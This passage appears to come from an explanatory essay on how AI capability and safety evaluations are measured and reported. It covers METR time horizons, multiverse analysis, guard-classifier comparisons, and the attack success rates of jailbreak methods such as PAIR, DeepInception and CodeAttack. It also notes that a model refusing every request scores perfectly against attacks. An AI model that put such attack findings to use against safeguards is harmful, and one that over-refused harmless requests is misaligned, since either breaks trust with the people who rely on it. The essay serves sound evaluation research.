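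The effect of excluding public tasks comes mostly from a few machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. On one of them, the success rate rose from zero to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate. METR cites the 40% drop as an example of how much a few tasks can affect one model's result.

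Combining reasonable choices can move an estimate further. METR's usual curve gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes, less than half the published figure, when the analysis uses only private tasks and corrects for errors in the human completion times. METR warns against relying on this correction, which extrapolates from the effect of adding more noise to the data.

Most of the changes METR tried kept the estimates within the original confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. This is weaker evidence that comparisons between models are stable, because two models' estimates can shift by different amounts within such wide intervals. METR doesn't report how often the models' ranking changes. Using only private tasks would reduce Opus 4.6's lead over most of the other models, since its estimate falls by 40% and theirs usually change little.

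Changing the task set can also affect models unequally. When METR (2026) introduced a new suite and new testing software in January, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Opus 4.5's horizon fell by about 28% relative to GPT-5's, enough to reverse a narrow lead.

Errors that affect all models equally distort comparisons much less. If the human task times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would double, but the order of the models and the growth trend would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that a plausible systematic error in human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis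 couldn't test whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, a bias that could affect the trend.

Even when a benchmark ranks systems correctly, the size of the gaps between their scores can also be misleading. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how task difficulty for AI varies with task length. Difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a small improvement in ability could produce a large increase in the time horizon within that range. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

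METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the statistical analysis. In November it published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the assessment adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A ranking based on automatically checked coding tasks may therefore not apply to other research work.

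### Applying these findings to safety tests

Safety tests share some of the components that caused these effects. A program that fails to recognise correct answers can make a capable model look weak. It can also make a guard model look worse than it is, as Young's experiment with Nemotron's missing verdicts suggested. Testers can check a sample of rejected outputs by hand before attributing a low score to the model.

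Red-team tests of agents also need a harness. The Astra results are a good reason to report what that harness lets the target remember and to use the same harness for every target in a comparison. They don't show whether changing the harness would raise or lower an attack success rate. Better memory might help a model recognise an attack that unfolds over many steps, or help it finish a harmful task.

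Replacing rigid scoring with a language-model judge is less reliable in safety tests than in capability benchmarks. Hua and colleagues gave their judge the correct answers, and when they replaced the Gemini judge with GPT-4o-mini on ARC-Challenge, no model's average accuracy changed by more than 0.8 points and the ranking of the seven models stayed the same. In safety tests, no answer key can settle whether a partly useful response is harmful, and in Zhang's experiment just rewording the judge's prompt changed the harmful rate. METR's problem with cheating is closer to the problem in safety tests, because the result depends on which successes the tester counts.

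ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and goals, so a tester can present the same game to every model. A determined attacker, however, will abandon a method that one model resists and look for another, and a fixed set of test configurations may not include the method that finally works. Poor configuration also makes a model look less capable in a puzzle game but makes the target of an attack look safer.

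Safety tests often have to measure rare failures. METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon, partly because estimating one would require many more tasks and be much more sensitive to methodological choices and broken tasks. Measuring the success rate of an attack that seldom works is difficult for the same reasons. If a judge misses no successes but wrongly accepts 1% of failures, the judge-error formula from the second section gives a measured accuracy of 50.5% when the true accuracy is 50%, but a measured attack success rate of about 1.5% when the true rate is 0.5%, triple the true rate.

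## Testing a comparison across many defensible configurations

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell further when METR combined two changes to its analysis than when it made either one alone. A multiverse analysis tests combinations across all the choices in an analysis. A researcher lists the defensible options for each choice, runs the comparison under every combination that makes sense, and reports all the results. Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the method in psychology, where researchers usually prepared their data one way and published only that result.

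### A psychology result analysed 120 ways

The first step is to state the claim being tested. For example, Durante, Rae and Griskevicius reported in 2013 that women's fertility during their monthly cycle affected how religious they said they were, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. In their first study, of 275 women, the effect was statistically significant (p = 0.012).

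Steegen et al. then listed five choices the original researchers had made in preparing the data: which days of the cycle counted as fertile, how to estimate the date of the next period, who counted as single, whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates. They justified the alternatives by taking them, where possible, from other papers by Durante and her collaborators. They found four other definitions of high and low fertility in those papers, which made five with the original.

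The options gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Sixty were inconsistent because they used a woman's reported cycle length at one step and her calculated cycle length at another. Removing these left 120 analyses.

Only 7 of the 120 analyses gave a significant result, and about 6 would do so on average if there were no effect. The p-values were also spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they would tend to be if there were no effect. Steegen et al. concluded that the finding was too fragile to take seriously.

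The second study, of 502 women, was less clear. Of the 210 consistent combinations, 49% gave a significant effect on social political attitudes. The result depended mainly on how to classify women who chose the questionnaire answer "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. The effect was significant in nearly every combination that counted these women as single and in none that counted them as in a relationship.

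A clearer questionnaire would have removed that choice and cut the 210 combinations to 70. Steegen et al. call this "deflating" the multiverse and prefer it to leaving the ambiguity in place. A red-team tester whose results depend on the judge could similarly define a successful attack more precisely. Committing to one analysis in advance would not have exposed the problem, because the results of the other combinations would have remained unknown.

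### Specification curves

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, propose a closely related method, with a standard graph and a significance test. They include an analysis only if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and isn't redundant. For example, a researcher who uses log(x + 1) doesn't need to add log(x + 1.1).

"Specification Curve Analysis" tested a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the names sound less threatening. Combining the options for five choices, such as which storms to leave out and which type of regression to use, produced 1,728 reasonable analyses. The specification curve plots their estimates from lowest to highest, with marks under each estimate showing which options were used. If one option appears mostly at the low end and its alternative mostly at the high end, that choice has a large effect on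 the estimate.

The 1,728 estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most had the sign that the original researchers predicted, but only 37 would have supported their claim statistically. Critics had already published four letters disputing the original analysis, partly on conflicting grounds. Some wanted to add another storm-damage term to the model, while others wanted to leave damage out. Simonsohn and colleagues found that readers could judge the claim without settling that argument, because even with the original storms and treatment of damage, changing almost any other arbitrary choice made the effect insignificant.

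The 1,728 estimates come from the same storms, so they aren't independent evidence. The significance test shuffles the names among the storms, which breaks any link between names and deaths, and reruns all the analyses. Repeating this many times shows what the whole curve tends to look like when names don't matter.

### Sampling a large set of choices

The number of combinations grows quickly. *RobustiPy*, a software library for these analyses, gives the example of a regression in which 10 optional control variables allow 1,024 models and 20 allow over a million. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest running a random sample of a few thousand when the full set is too large.

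Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, applied the method to machine learning, where many settings are continuous and each run requires training a model. They started with a Sobol sequence, which spreads the first trials more evenly than random sampling does. They then fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at untried settings and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. They chose each new batch of trials to reduce the total uncertainty as much as possible, then refitted the Gaussian process. A search for the best setting would have concentrated on promising regions and left the rest largely unexplored.

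Their first study concerned optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network's weights during training. Wilson and colleagues had reported in 2017 that an older method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, beat newer ones such as Adam. Bell and colleagues trained an image classifier with both, varying the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and a minor Adam setting called epsilon. SGD did better over a wide middle range of learning rates. Adam did better below 0.001 and, with more uncertainty, at the highest rates. (The paper puts the top of SGD's range at $10^{1/2}$, but the search stopped at 1, so the intended figure is probably $10^{-1/2}$, or about 0.3.)

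The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the gap between the optimizers, and epsilon for almost none. Two earlier replications had eliminated SGD's advantage by tuning epsilon, which showed that exceptions exist but not how common they are. Each trial used the same learning rate for both optimizers, much as a tester might use the same threshold for two classifiers. Bell and colleagues suggest that the choice of optimizer may hardly matter once the learning rate is appropriate.

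The second study examined a disputed claim that networks trained with a larger batch size (more training examples per adjustment) perform worse on new data. It covered batch sizes from 16 to 8,192, a range of learning rates, three network designs and three data sets. On two of the data sets, accuracy stayed steady as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size, which the study could not have found by varying only one of the two settings.

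The evidence for that interaction is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The data favoured a model with the interaction over one without it by a factor of only about 1.7, or about 3 after the researchers left out the third data set, on which no network learned anything useful. They also discarded 124 of the 224 runs because training failed or didn't reach 99% accuracy on the training data. Another researcher might have chosen a lower cut-off.

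### Twelve configurations for two classifiers

The same steps work for a comparison of safety classifiers. Suppose a developer claims that classifier A has a higher F1 than classifier B. A tester considers three thresholds, two wordings of the policy prompt, and two text lengths (the start of each message or all of it). The table uses invented numbers to show A's lead over B in points.

| Threshold | Policy 1, start only | Policy 1, full text | Policy 2, start only | Policy 2, full text | Average |
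|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +11 | +9 | +8 | +6 | +8.5 |
| 0.3 | +4 | +3 | +1 | −1 | +1.75 |
| 0.5 | −7 | −5 | −6 | −4 | −5.5 |

This grid needs only four runs of each classifier, because the tester can apply all three thresholds to saved scores.

All 12 combinations are possible here, but in other analyses some choices exist only if the analyst has made a particular earlier choice. *Boba*, a program for writing multiverse analyses (Liu, Kale and colleagues, 2020), handles such choices. In a red-team test, for example, a judge that returns a score needs a threshold, but keyword matching doesn't. Two scoring judges with three possible thresholds each, plus keyword matching, give seven combinations instead of nine.

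Some configurations are valid in principle but fail when run. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) want researchers to report these failures, which published papers usually omit. For example, a classifier might often return no readable verdict with one template. If the tester dropped that template without saying so, the classifier would look more dependable than it is.

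A leads in 7 of the 12 configurations, with a median lead of 2 points. Neither figure is much use to an operator, because the threshold accounts for about 92% of the variance in the grid. A's average lead falls by 14 points when the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Changing the policy wording moves the lead by less than 2 points, and changing the text length moves it by half a point.

Even the half-point average effect of text length is misleading. Using the full text lowers A's lead by 1 or 2 points at the two lower thresholds and raises it by 2 points at the 0.5 threshold. These effects nearly cancel in the average, so a tester should check the individual cells before calling a choice harmless.

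Some claims do hold up across a grid. In one case study, Linde and colleagues re-examined a finding that news outlets cover China more when their country trades more with it. They varied six choices, giving 144 combinations, and every estimate was positive, though some of the intervals included zero. Similarly, if A's lead had ranged from 2 to 11 points, the developer's claim would have been uncertain in size but not in direction.

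### Why 7 of 12 is not a probability

It is a mistake to read 7 of 12 as a 58% chance that A is the better classifier. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman discuss this mistake in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, and an earlier survey of multiverse graphs named it the "illusion of probability". The configurations may not be equally likely to be right, and they aren't independent. All 12 use the same test items, so an unusual batch of items could shift many of the results in the same direction.

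The fraction is only the chance that a tester who picked one of these 12 cells at random would find A ahead. But testers don't pick at random, and many leave the threshold at 0.5, where B leads in every cell.

The fraction also depends on how finely the tester divides each choice. If the tester adds two thresholds very close to an existing one and gets the same leads as at that threshold, those leads are counted three times.

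| Thresholds in the grid | A leads | Share | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 7 of 12 | 58% | +2 |
| The same, plus 0.09 and 0.11 | 15 of 20 | 75% | +6 |
| The same, plus 0.49 and 0.51 | 7 of 20 | 35% | −4 |

The classifiers are the same in all three rows. The Variant Sensitivity Measure for attacks has the same weakness, because adding settings that rarely work raises it.

A rule against redundant options would exclude these additions, but A's share would still depend on which other thresholds the tester included. A threshold of 0.2 is different enough from 0.1 and 0.3 to be worth testing. If the tester added it and A led in all four new cells, A's share would rise to 11 of 16, or 69%. If the tester added 0.7 instead and B led in all four, A's share would fall to 7 of 16, or 44%. The averages at the original thresholds wouldn't change in either case, which is a good reason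 to report them separately.

Counting wins also gives a 1-point lead the same weight as an 11-point lead. In two of the 12 cells, the lead is at most 1 point, which could easily be sampling error. Without those two, A leads in six cells and B in four.

Testers could adapt the shuffling test from specification curves to check whether chance explains the results. They would randomly swap A's and B's outputs on each test item, make the same swaps in every configuration, recalculate all 12 leads, and repeat this many times. The result would depend heavily on how they summarize the leads. The median is close to zero here because large leads in opposite directions offset each other, so a test of the median might show nothing unusual even if the classifiers clearly differ at both 0.1 and 0.5.

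The survey that Rohrer and colleagues discuss recommends treating the result of every justified configuration as possible, without assigning probabilities. The possible results in the grid then range from A leading by 11 points to B leading by 7. This is a weak conclusion, but an operator can strengthen it by ruling out configurations. An operator who can't accept the false alarms at 0.1 can ignore the first row, which reduces A's largest possible lead to 4 points.

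### The dispute over reasonable options

The results of a multiverse analysis depend on which options the researcher includes. *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science* (Ganslmeier and Vlandas, 2025) varied the statistical models behind four research questions and found that the results were often unstable. Katrin Auspurg, a sociologist, reanalysed part of the work and objected that many of the models should not have been included. Her research group's summary, *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (Quantitative Social Research, 2025), contrasts "a few thoughtful models" with "billions of regressions".

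According to Rohrer and colleagues, Auspurg first specified exactly which quantity the models should estimate. Many of the models were then no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the variation. The original analysis had therefore mixed uncertainty about the quantity's value with uncertainty about which quantity to estimate.

*Reply to Auspurg* (Ganslmeier and Vlandas, 2025) disputes that anyone can identify the justified models so cleanly. Researchers disagree about which control variables cause bias, which countries belong in a sample and which of several indices best measures democracy. Narrowing the set of models first may assume away the disagreement the analysis is meant to examine. The reply adds that even in Auspurg's restricted set of models, which estimated the effect of union membership on social spending, over 65% of the estimates were statistically insignificant.

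A large share of insignificant results doesn't show that the estimates contradict one another, since a small sample can also make an estimate insignificant. This weakens the last argument, but the general point still holds, because a researcher who can declare options unjustified after seeing the results can produce almost any degree of robustness.

Another dispute shows how much the choice of specifications matters. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that ran specification curves on the same three data sets about teenagers and digital technology. One concluded that any link with well-being was small. The other disagreed with some of the first team's choices, looked specifically at girls and social media, and found a substantial negative link. Linde and colleagues recommend a smaller set of important combinations, chosen and registered in advance, because researchers can influence the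 result by selecting the options.

### Equivalent and non-equivalent choices in safety tests

In 2021, Del Giudice and Gangestad proposed a way to sort the options. As Rohrer and colleagues explain it, options that a researcher has good reason to consider equivalent belong in one multiverse. Other options differ in a way that matters, because one may measure the concept less well, estimate a different effect, or give a less precise answer. When the researcher can't tell whether options are equivalent, as with many choices of control variables, the advice is to run separate analyses. Rohrer and colleagues expect such uncertain cases to be common and warn that researchers could classify options according to which results they like.

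Whether two options are equivalent depends on the claim. For an operator who can accept false alarms on at most 1% of safe messages, thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 aren't equivalent if only one meets that limit. The defensible options are different ways of finding a threshold that does, such as tuning on different samples of past traffic. Each classifier would then have its own threshold, and the rows of the 12-cell grid would be tuning methods instead of fixed thresholds. If the operator has no target yet, the grid is better split by threshold, with A ahead in every cell at 0.1, B ahead in every cell at 0.5, and no clear leader at 0.3. The two policy prompts belong in the same grid only if they define harm in the same way.

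Judges are harder to sort. Keyword matching doesn't belong in a grid meant to measure harmful help, because it counts a useless translation of the request as a success. Judges with strict and lenient definitions of success measure different things, so their results should go in separate grids. The 12 prompts in Zhang's judge experiment were meant to be equivalent, but the choice among them belongs in the uncertain group until someone checks them against human labels.

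Which system prompts to test depends on who controls the prompt, so the claim has to specify this. If the claim concerns a chatbot that a company runs with fixed instructions, small rewordings of those instructions are reasonable alternatives but removing them is not, so Llama 3.1's much lower attack success rate without a system prompt would be irrelevant. If the claim concerns a downloaded model, an attacker can delete or replace the system prompt, so the result without one describes a real threat and needs its own grid of configurations.

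Attempt budgets are the clearest case. Putting one-attempt and any-of-392 ASR in one grid would create the kind of variation that Auspurg criticised. A tester can instead build a separate grid for each budget and vary the random seed or use equivalent wordings of the judge's prompt within it. The number of test requests raises a different problem. Samples of 50 and 400 requests from the same source estimate the same ASR, but the smaller sample gives a noisier estimate. Weighting the two equally would make the comparison look less stable than it would with the larger sample alone.

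## What evaluation reports disclose, and practices that reveal sensitivity

Readers can check whether a comparison would hold under another configuration only if the testers disclose the one they used. In their literature review, Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the accompanying code, though they didn't count the cases. Without a clear definition or the code, readers can't tell whether a published ASR is one-attempt or any-of-K.

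### Missing subsets, judges and intervals

Common sets of harmful prompts contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and researchers often use just part of one. Beyer and colleagues list studies that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, and complain that many papers document the selection poorly or not at all. Two random subsets of 50 from the same 500 prompts would share only about 5 on average. An undocumented subset may also overlap with the data used to train a defence, which would make the defence look stronger than it is.

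Judging methods vary just as much. Some researchers train their own classifier, others use a published one or prompt a general-purpose model, and some don't specify a method. Most papers also omit measures of uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an earlier review in which only 16% of 445 benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That review covered benchmark articles in general, so the share for safety tests could differ.

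AI developers also use different attack assumptions, attempt budgets, judges and reporting conventions, which makes their models hard to compare. A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's testing and risks. Ulurmak and Kurban accept system cards as authoritative on the developer's declared procedure, but not as independent evidence that the model is safer than a competitor's. When a study omits details such as the judge or the attempt budget, they keep only a narrower, qualitative version of its claim.

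### Accounts from practitioners

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who had created or reused red-team data sets. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews provide little evidence about testing inside AI companies.

One participant removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with their labels. In Zhang's experiment, copyright requests accounted for most of the judge's sensitivity to its own prompt, so results reported as HarmBench with and without those prompts are not comparable.

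Another participant complained that judges built on language models, including StrongREJECT's, can give different scores for the same prompt. He considered wrong verdicts rare but thought unstable scores make it hard to enforce a threshold. This is one person's experience, but testers can easily check for this by running the judge several times on saved responses. Repeated runs reveal random variation but not a consistent error, so Nguyen and colleagues want testers to report a judge's consistency separately from its agreement with human labels.

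Eight of the 22 participants used some form of human evaluation, and most had no specific criteria for choosing annotators. One had run a competition with more than 2 million chats, too many for people to read. Reviewers could estimate the share of harmful chats to within about 3 percentage points by reading a random sample of 1,000. If harmful chats were rare, the testers would also need a separate sample of the chats the judge flagged to check its precision.

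### Threshold curves and paired gaps

Reporting F1 at only one threshold can hide the fact that one classifier's lead over another disappears at other thresholds, as with classifiers A and B in the second section. If testers publish each classifier's TPR and FPR across the threshold range, operators can calculate F1 for their own threshold and base rate.

Readers can't calculate a paired interval for the gap between two models from their separate scores. In the second section's example, 75 of 150 requests break the first model and 60 of the same requests break the second. If every request that breaks the second model also breaks the first, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 5 to 15 points. If no request breaks both, it runs from about −5 to 25. Testers can let readers calculate the interval by publishing how many requests break both models, only the first, only the second, and neither.

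A model can also have a low attack success rate (ASR) because it refuses too much. One that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless. Beyer and colleagues therefore want researchers who propose a defence to report refusals of harmless requests alongside ASR, which few currently do. Measuring these refusals takes little compute because the test needs only one response per request and no attack.

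### Checking judges on each model and attack

Publishing results from several judges shows when rankings depend on the choice of judge. Beyer and colleagues recommend using at least two popular judges, since judging takes few resources compared with running an attack. However, two judges can agree and both be wrong.

Human checks can find such errors, but an overall accuracy figure may hide them if they affect only one system. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4-based judge both frequently misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models. Some attacks also make a model produce confused text that judges tend to count as a success. Researchers rarely measure a judge's accuracy separately for each target model, and report it even less often.

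Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses by hand for a new attack or defence. If the judge is wrong on 10 of them, the 95% interval for its error rate is roughly 5% to 18%. That is precise enough to detect a failure as common as the back-translations that Nguyen and colleagues found, but not to correct a gap of a few percentage points.

Checking 100 responses for every combination of model and attack would take 2,400 labels with eight attacks and three models. Concentrating on the systems in the main claim reduces that number. Nguyen and colleagues advise labelling both the responses on which judges disagree and a representative sample of the full set. They also advise disclosing whether the annotators knew which model or attack they were assessing.

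### Results by number of attempts and matched baselines

A curve of ASR against the number of attempts shows whether one attack succeeds most often at every budget or only at some. Researchers have also measured budgets in queries per success, computing time, money and the number of arithmetic operations.

A matched baseline shows how much an attack adds beyond repeating the request. For an attack that gets five responses per request, Nguyen and colleagues recommend sending the unchanged request five times as well as once, with the same model settings. Their results for Vicuna, as scored by the Qwen3 judge, show why this is useful.

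| Method | Target responses per request | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged request | 1 | 24% |
| DeepInception | 1 | 32% |
| PAIR | Up to 9 | 34% |
| ICA | 1 | 44% |
| Translation | 4 | 6% |

DeepInception beats the unchanged request by 8 points, which is only 4 of the 50 requests. PAIR beats it by 10, but PAIR had up to nine responses, so repeating the unchanged request might close the gap. Translation does worse than the unchanged request. On Llama 2, with one response each, DeepInception succeeded on 30% of requests and the unchanged requests never succeeded, which is much better evidence that the attack works. A baseline from one model therefore can't be used for another.

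Averages can also mislead if readers don't know what they include. The average keyword-matching ASR in this study is 68.3% over the eight attacks but 62.1% if the unchanged requests are counted as a ninth method.

### Saved item-level outputs

Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the logged data weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. Maple and colleagues point out that papers often report ASR for several variants of an attack without reporting the overlap, so readers can't calculate Union Coverage, the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds. If two variants each have an ASR of 50%, together they might succeed on anywhere from 50% to 100% of the requests.

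The checklist by Nguyen and colleagues asks testers to save:

- every prompt and response in order, with the search it belongs to;
- every judge score, and every decision to stop or to choose one response over another;
- failed calls, retries and judge outputs that the software couldn't read;
- the versions and settings of the target model, attack and judge.

Their own study doesn't meet this standard. It doesn't document the history of attempts for each request, and its records don't fully specify which responses each judge received.

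### Mozilla's comparability rule

Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* describes an automatic rule for which guard-model scores can be ranked together. The rule is part of any-guardrail, a software library whose documentation includes benchmark results for each guard. The library ranks two scores together only if they have the same data set revision, label mapping (which labels count as harmful), metric, threshold policy and harness. For example, it keeps F1 at a threshold of 0.5 separate from F1 at the best threshold, and results on the November 2023 version of ToxicChat separate from those on the January 2024 version.

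Each score also has a source, either a published page or a run of Mozilla's own harness. A missing score appears as a dash, not a zero. In the documentation's example, a prompt-injection guard from deepset has an F1 of 0.91, with a warning that deepset trained it on the data set used for the score.

The rule would have kept Qwen3Guard's strict and loose scores apart, because the two modes map "controversial" to different labels. But matching fields don't guarantee a fair comparison, since two guards can both use a threshold of 0.5 when it suits only one of them.

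The harness field can also be too vague. In the deepset example, it shows only that the score came from a model card, which is a developer's description of its model. The rule would treat another developer's score with the same entry as comparable, even if the two developers had used different software. A more specific entry would solve this. The example record also has no interval, so a 1-point lead could still be due to chance.

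### A model report for two classifiers

This invented comparison covers two classifiers, E and F, for an operator who can accept false alarms on about 2% of safe prompts.

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Claim | E catches more harmful English prompts than F when each flags about 2% of safe ones |
| Test set | 500 harmful and 1,000 safe prompts, with version and item identifiers |
| Input | Each guard's own template, the same written policy, no truncation |
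| Thresholds | 0.62 for E and 0.18 for F, from 1,000 separate safe prompts |
| Harmful prompts caught | E 410 (82%), F 380 (76%) |
| Safe prompts flagged | E 21 (2.1%), F 17 (1.7%) |
| Paired counts, harmful prompts | Both catch 355, only E 55, only F 25, neither 65 |
| Gap | 6 points, 95% interval about 2.5 to 9.5 |
| Threshold curve | E catches more at every FPR from 0.5% to 5% |
| Both thresholds at 0.5 | E catches 85% and flags 3.4% of safe prompts; F catches 62% and flags 0.6% |
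| Two other wordings of the policy | E leads by 4 and 7 points |
| No verdict | None for E; 12 for F (3 harmful, 9 safe), counted as not flagged |

At a shared threshold of 0.5, E leads F by 23 points in harmful prompts caught, mostly because F flags prompts less readily at that threshold. The threshold curve also resolves the objection that E raised four more false alarms than F on the test set. If an operator blocked the prompts with missing verdicts instead of allowing them, F would catch 383 harmful prompts, but it would also flag 26 safe ones and exceed the 2% limit.

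The results support the claim for English prompts from this source. They don't cover chatbot responses or operators with a different limit on false alarms.

### A model report for two attacks

The second invented report compares attacks P and Q on one model. The testers use the same 200 requests for both and count an attack as successful if the response gives specific, usable help. They disclose the model version, system prompt and temperature, and let every response finish. They generate ten responses to each request, even after one succeeds. P needs one call to a second model for each response, while Q needs none.

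| Responses per request | Unchanged request | Attack P | Attack Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 18% | 11% |
| 5 | 6% | 31% | 33% |
| 10 | 9% | 36% | 45% |

With one response, P breaks 24 requests that Q doesn't, and Q breaks 10 that P doesn't, so P leads by 7 points (95% interval about 1 to 13). With ten responses, Q breaks 38 requests that P doesn't, and P breaks 20 that Q doesn't, so Q leads by 9 points (about 2 to 16).

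For each attack, the testers then take 50 of the requests it broke with ten responses. People who don't know which attack was used read one flagged response per request, and confirm 46 of P's and 37 of Q's. Applying these shares to all the broken requests gives a success rate of about 33% for both attacks, so Q's lead disappears. The true rates could be higher, because a request with one false success may also have a real one among its other responses.

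People also read 100 unflagged responses from each attack and find nothing harmful. The judge could still be missing a success in up to about 3% of such responses, and those misses could add up over ten attempts. The test suggests that P does better with one response, but doesn't establish which does better with ten.

### Cheap re-scoring and costly reruns

Many of these additions need no new model runs. Testers can calculate threshold curves, paired gaps and Union Coverage from saved outputs in minutes. Plotting ASR against attempts also takes almost no extra work, provided that the attack didn't stop at its first success. The most demanding additions are a second judge, which takes computing time, and human checks, which take staff time.

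Changing the system prompt, template or temperature requires new runs. For a classifier, this usually means one more pass through the test set, but an attack may need a new search. Maple and colleagues therefore ask researchers only to report each setting they tried, along with the best, mean and combined results, rather than to test every possible setting. They argue that this adds little work, because anyone who reports a best result has already run the alternatives.

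Matched baselines need new runs but take little compute compared with most attacks. Beyer and colleagues estimate that PAIR needs as many responses from the model that revises the prompts as from the target, so sending the target the unchanged request equally often would require half as many responses in total. For GCG with its default settings and one final response, a one-response baseline would add about 0.2% to the number of forward passes.

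Incomplete reporting also leaves other researchers with more work. If a team publishes results on its own subset with its own set-up, anyone who wants a fair comparison has to rerun the baselines. Beyer and colleagues propose that each new benchmark include a small fixed subset for quick experiments and require the full set for headline claims. They admit that reviewers might come to accept the subset as sufficient.

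### The value of small studies

Larger tests could exclude academic groups that have little computing power. Beyer and colleagues take this objection seriously and cite a study that used only 50 requests to show convincingly that attacks adapted to a particular model can reach very high success rates. They also cite evidence that 100 well-chosen questions can reliably approximate a model's score on MMLU, a capability test with more than 15,000 questions. It is less clear whether the same approach would work for harmful requests, because attacks may succeed on different requests for different models.

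With 50 requests per attack and ASRs near 50%, two attacks in an unpaired comparison must differ by about 20 points for the 95% confidence interval on the difference to exclude zero. A study this small can therefore detect a large effect but can't rank attacks a few points apart. An inaccurate judge can also produce a large effect, as when keyword matching gave the translation attack a 96% ASR, so small studies need human checks as much as large ones do.

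Red-teamers looking for new kinds of failure don't need most of this reporting. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, one serious example proves that a failure is possible, even without a success rate. Attempt budgets and judge error rates matter when someone uses the examples to claim that one system is safer than another.

### Publishing results without publishing attacks

Full records of successful attacks could help someone misuse a model. Nguyen and colleagues want researchers to release enough for an audit while handling sensitive outputs appropriately, but don't specify how. Most of the calculations in the two model reports need only item identifiers, scores, labels and attempt numbers, which testers can publish without the attack prompts or harmful responses. But outsiders need the responses to check the judge, so a sensible compromise is to publish the scores and share the text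 only with vetted reviewers.

Another drawback of publishing test items is that developers may train on them. Beyer and colleagues propose separate sets for training and evaluation, with new evaluation items released regularly. Red-teamers can also lose access to the models they test. One participant interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reported that OpenAI had banned the lab from using its models after red-team work triggered a usage violation. Such a ban could also prevent a lab from repeating its own test.

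### Selective reporting and who could require more

Even a detailed report can mislead if the testers choose which configurations to include after seeing the results. Maple and colleagues' proposal relies on researchers to disclose every setting they tried. A reader who sees three settings can't tell whether the researchers ran three or thirty. Publishing the planned configurations before the runs and logging every call both make omissions easier to detect.

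Papers can also report results selectively in their abstracts. Maple and colleagues praise the CodeAttack paper for reporting results by encoding type and programming language. On Claude 2, the attack's ASR was 24% with Python and 74% with Go, but the abstract gives only one best-case result. Later papers often use such headline figures as baselines, even when the original paper discloses the variation.

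Researchers who tune their own attack but run competing attacks at default settings can make theirs look stronger without hiding anything. Reporting how many settings they tried for each attack would reveal the uneven tuning.

Beyer and colleagues want conference organisers to make reporting rules mandatory and reviewers to reject papers that ignore them. Conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR already have reproducibility guidelines, but Beyer and colleagues argue that general rules are less likely to be taken seriously than rules written for a particular field.

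Regulation gives developers another reason to produce evidence that outsiders can interpret. Ulurmak and Kurban cite the EU AI Act and assurance guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, as reasons to produce such evidence, but not as a common test procedure. Some people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed based their criteria for harmful responses on the Act or on guidelines from Anthropic and OpenAI. Testers who follow different guidelines may be measuring different kinds of harm, so they need to disclose which guideline and version they used.
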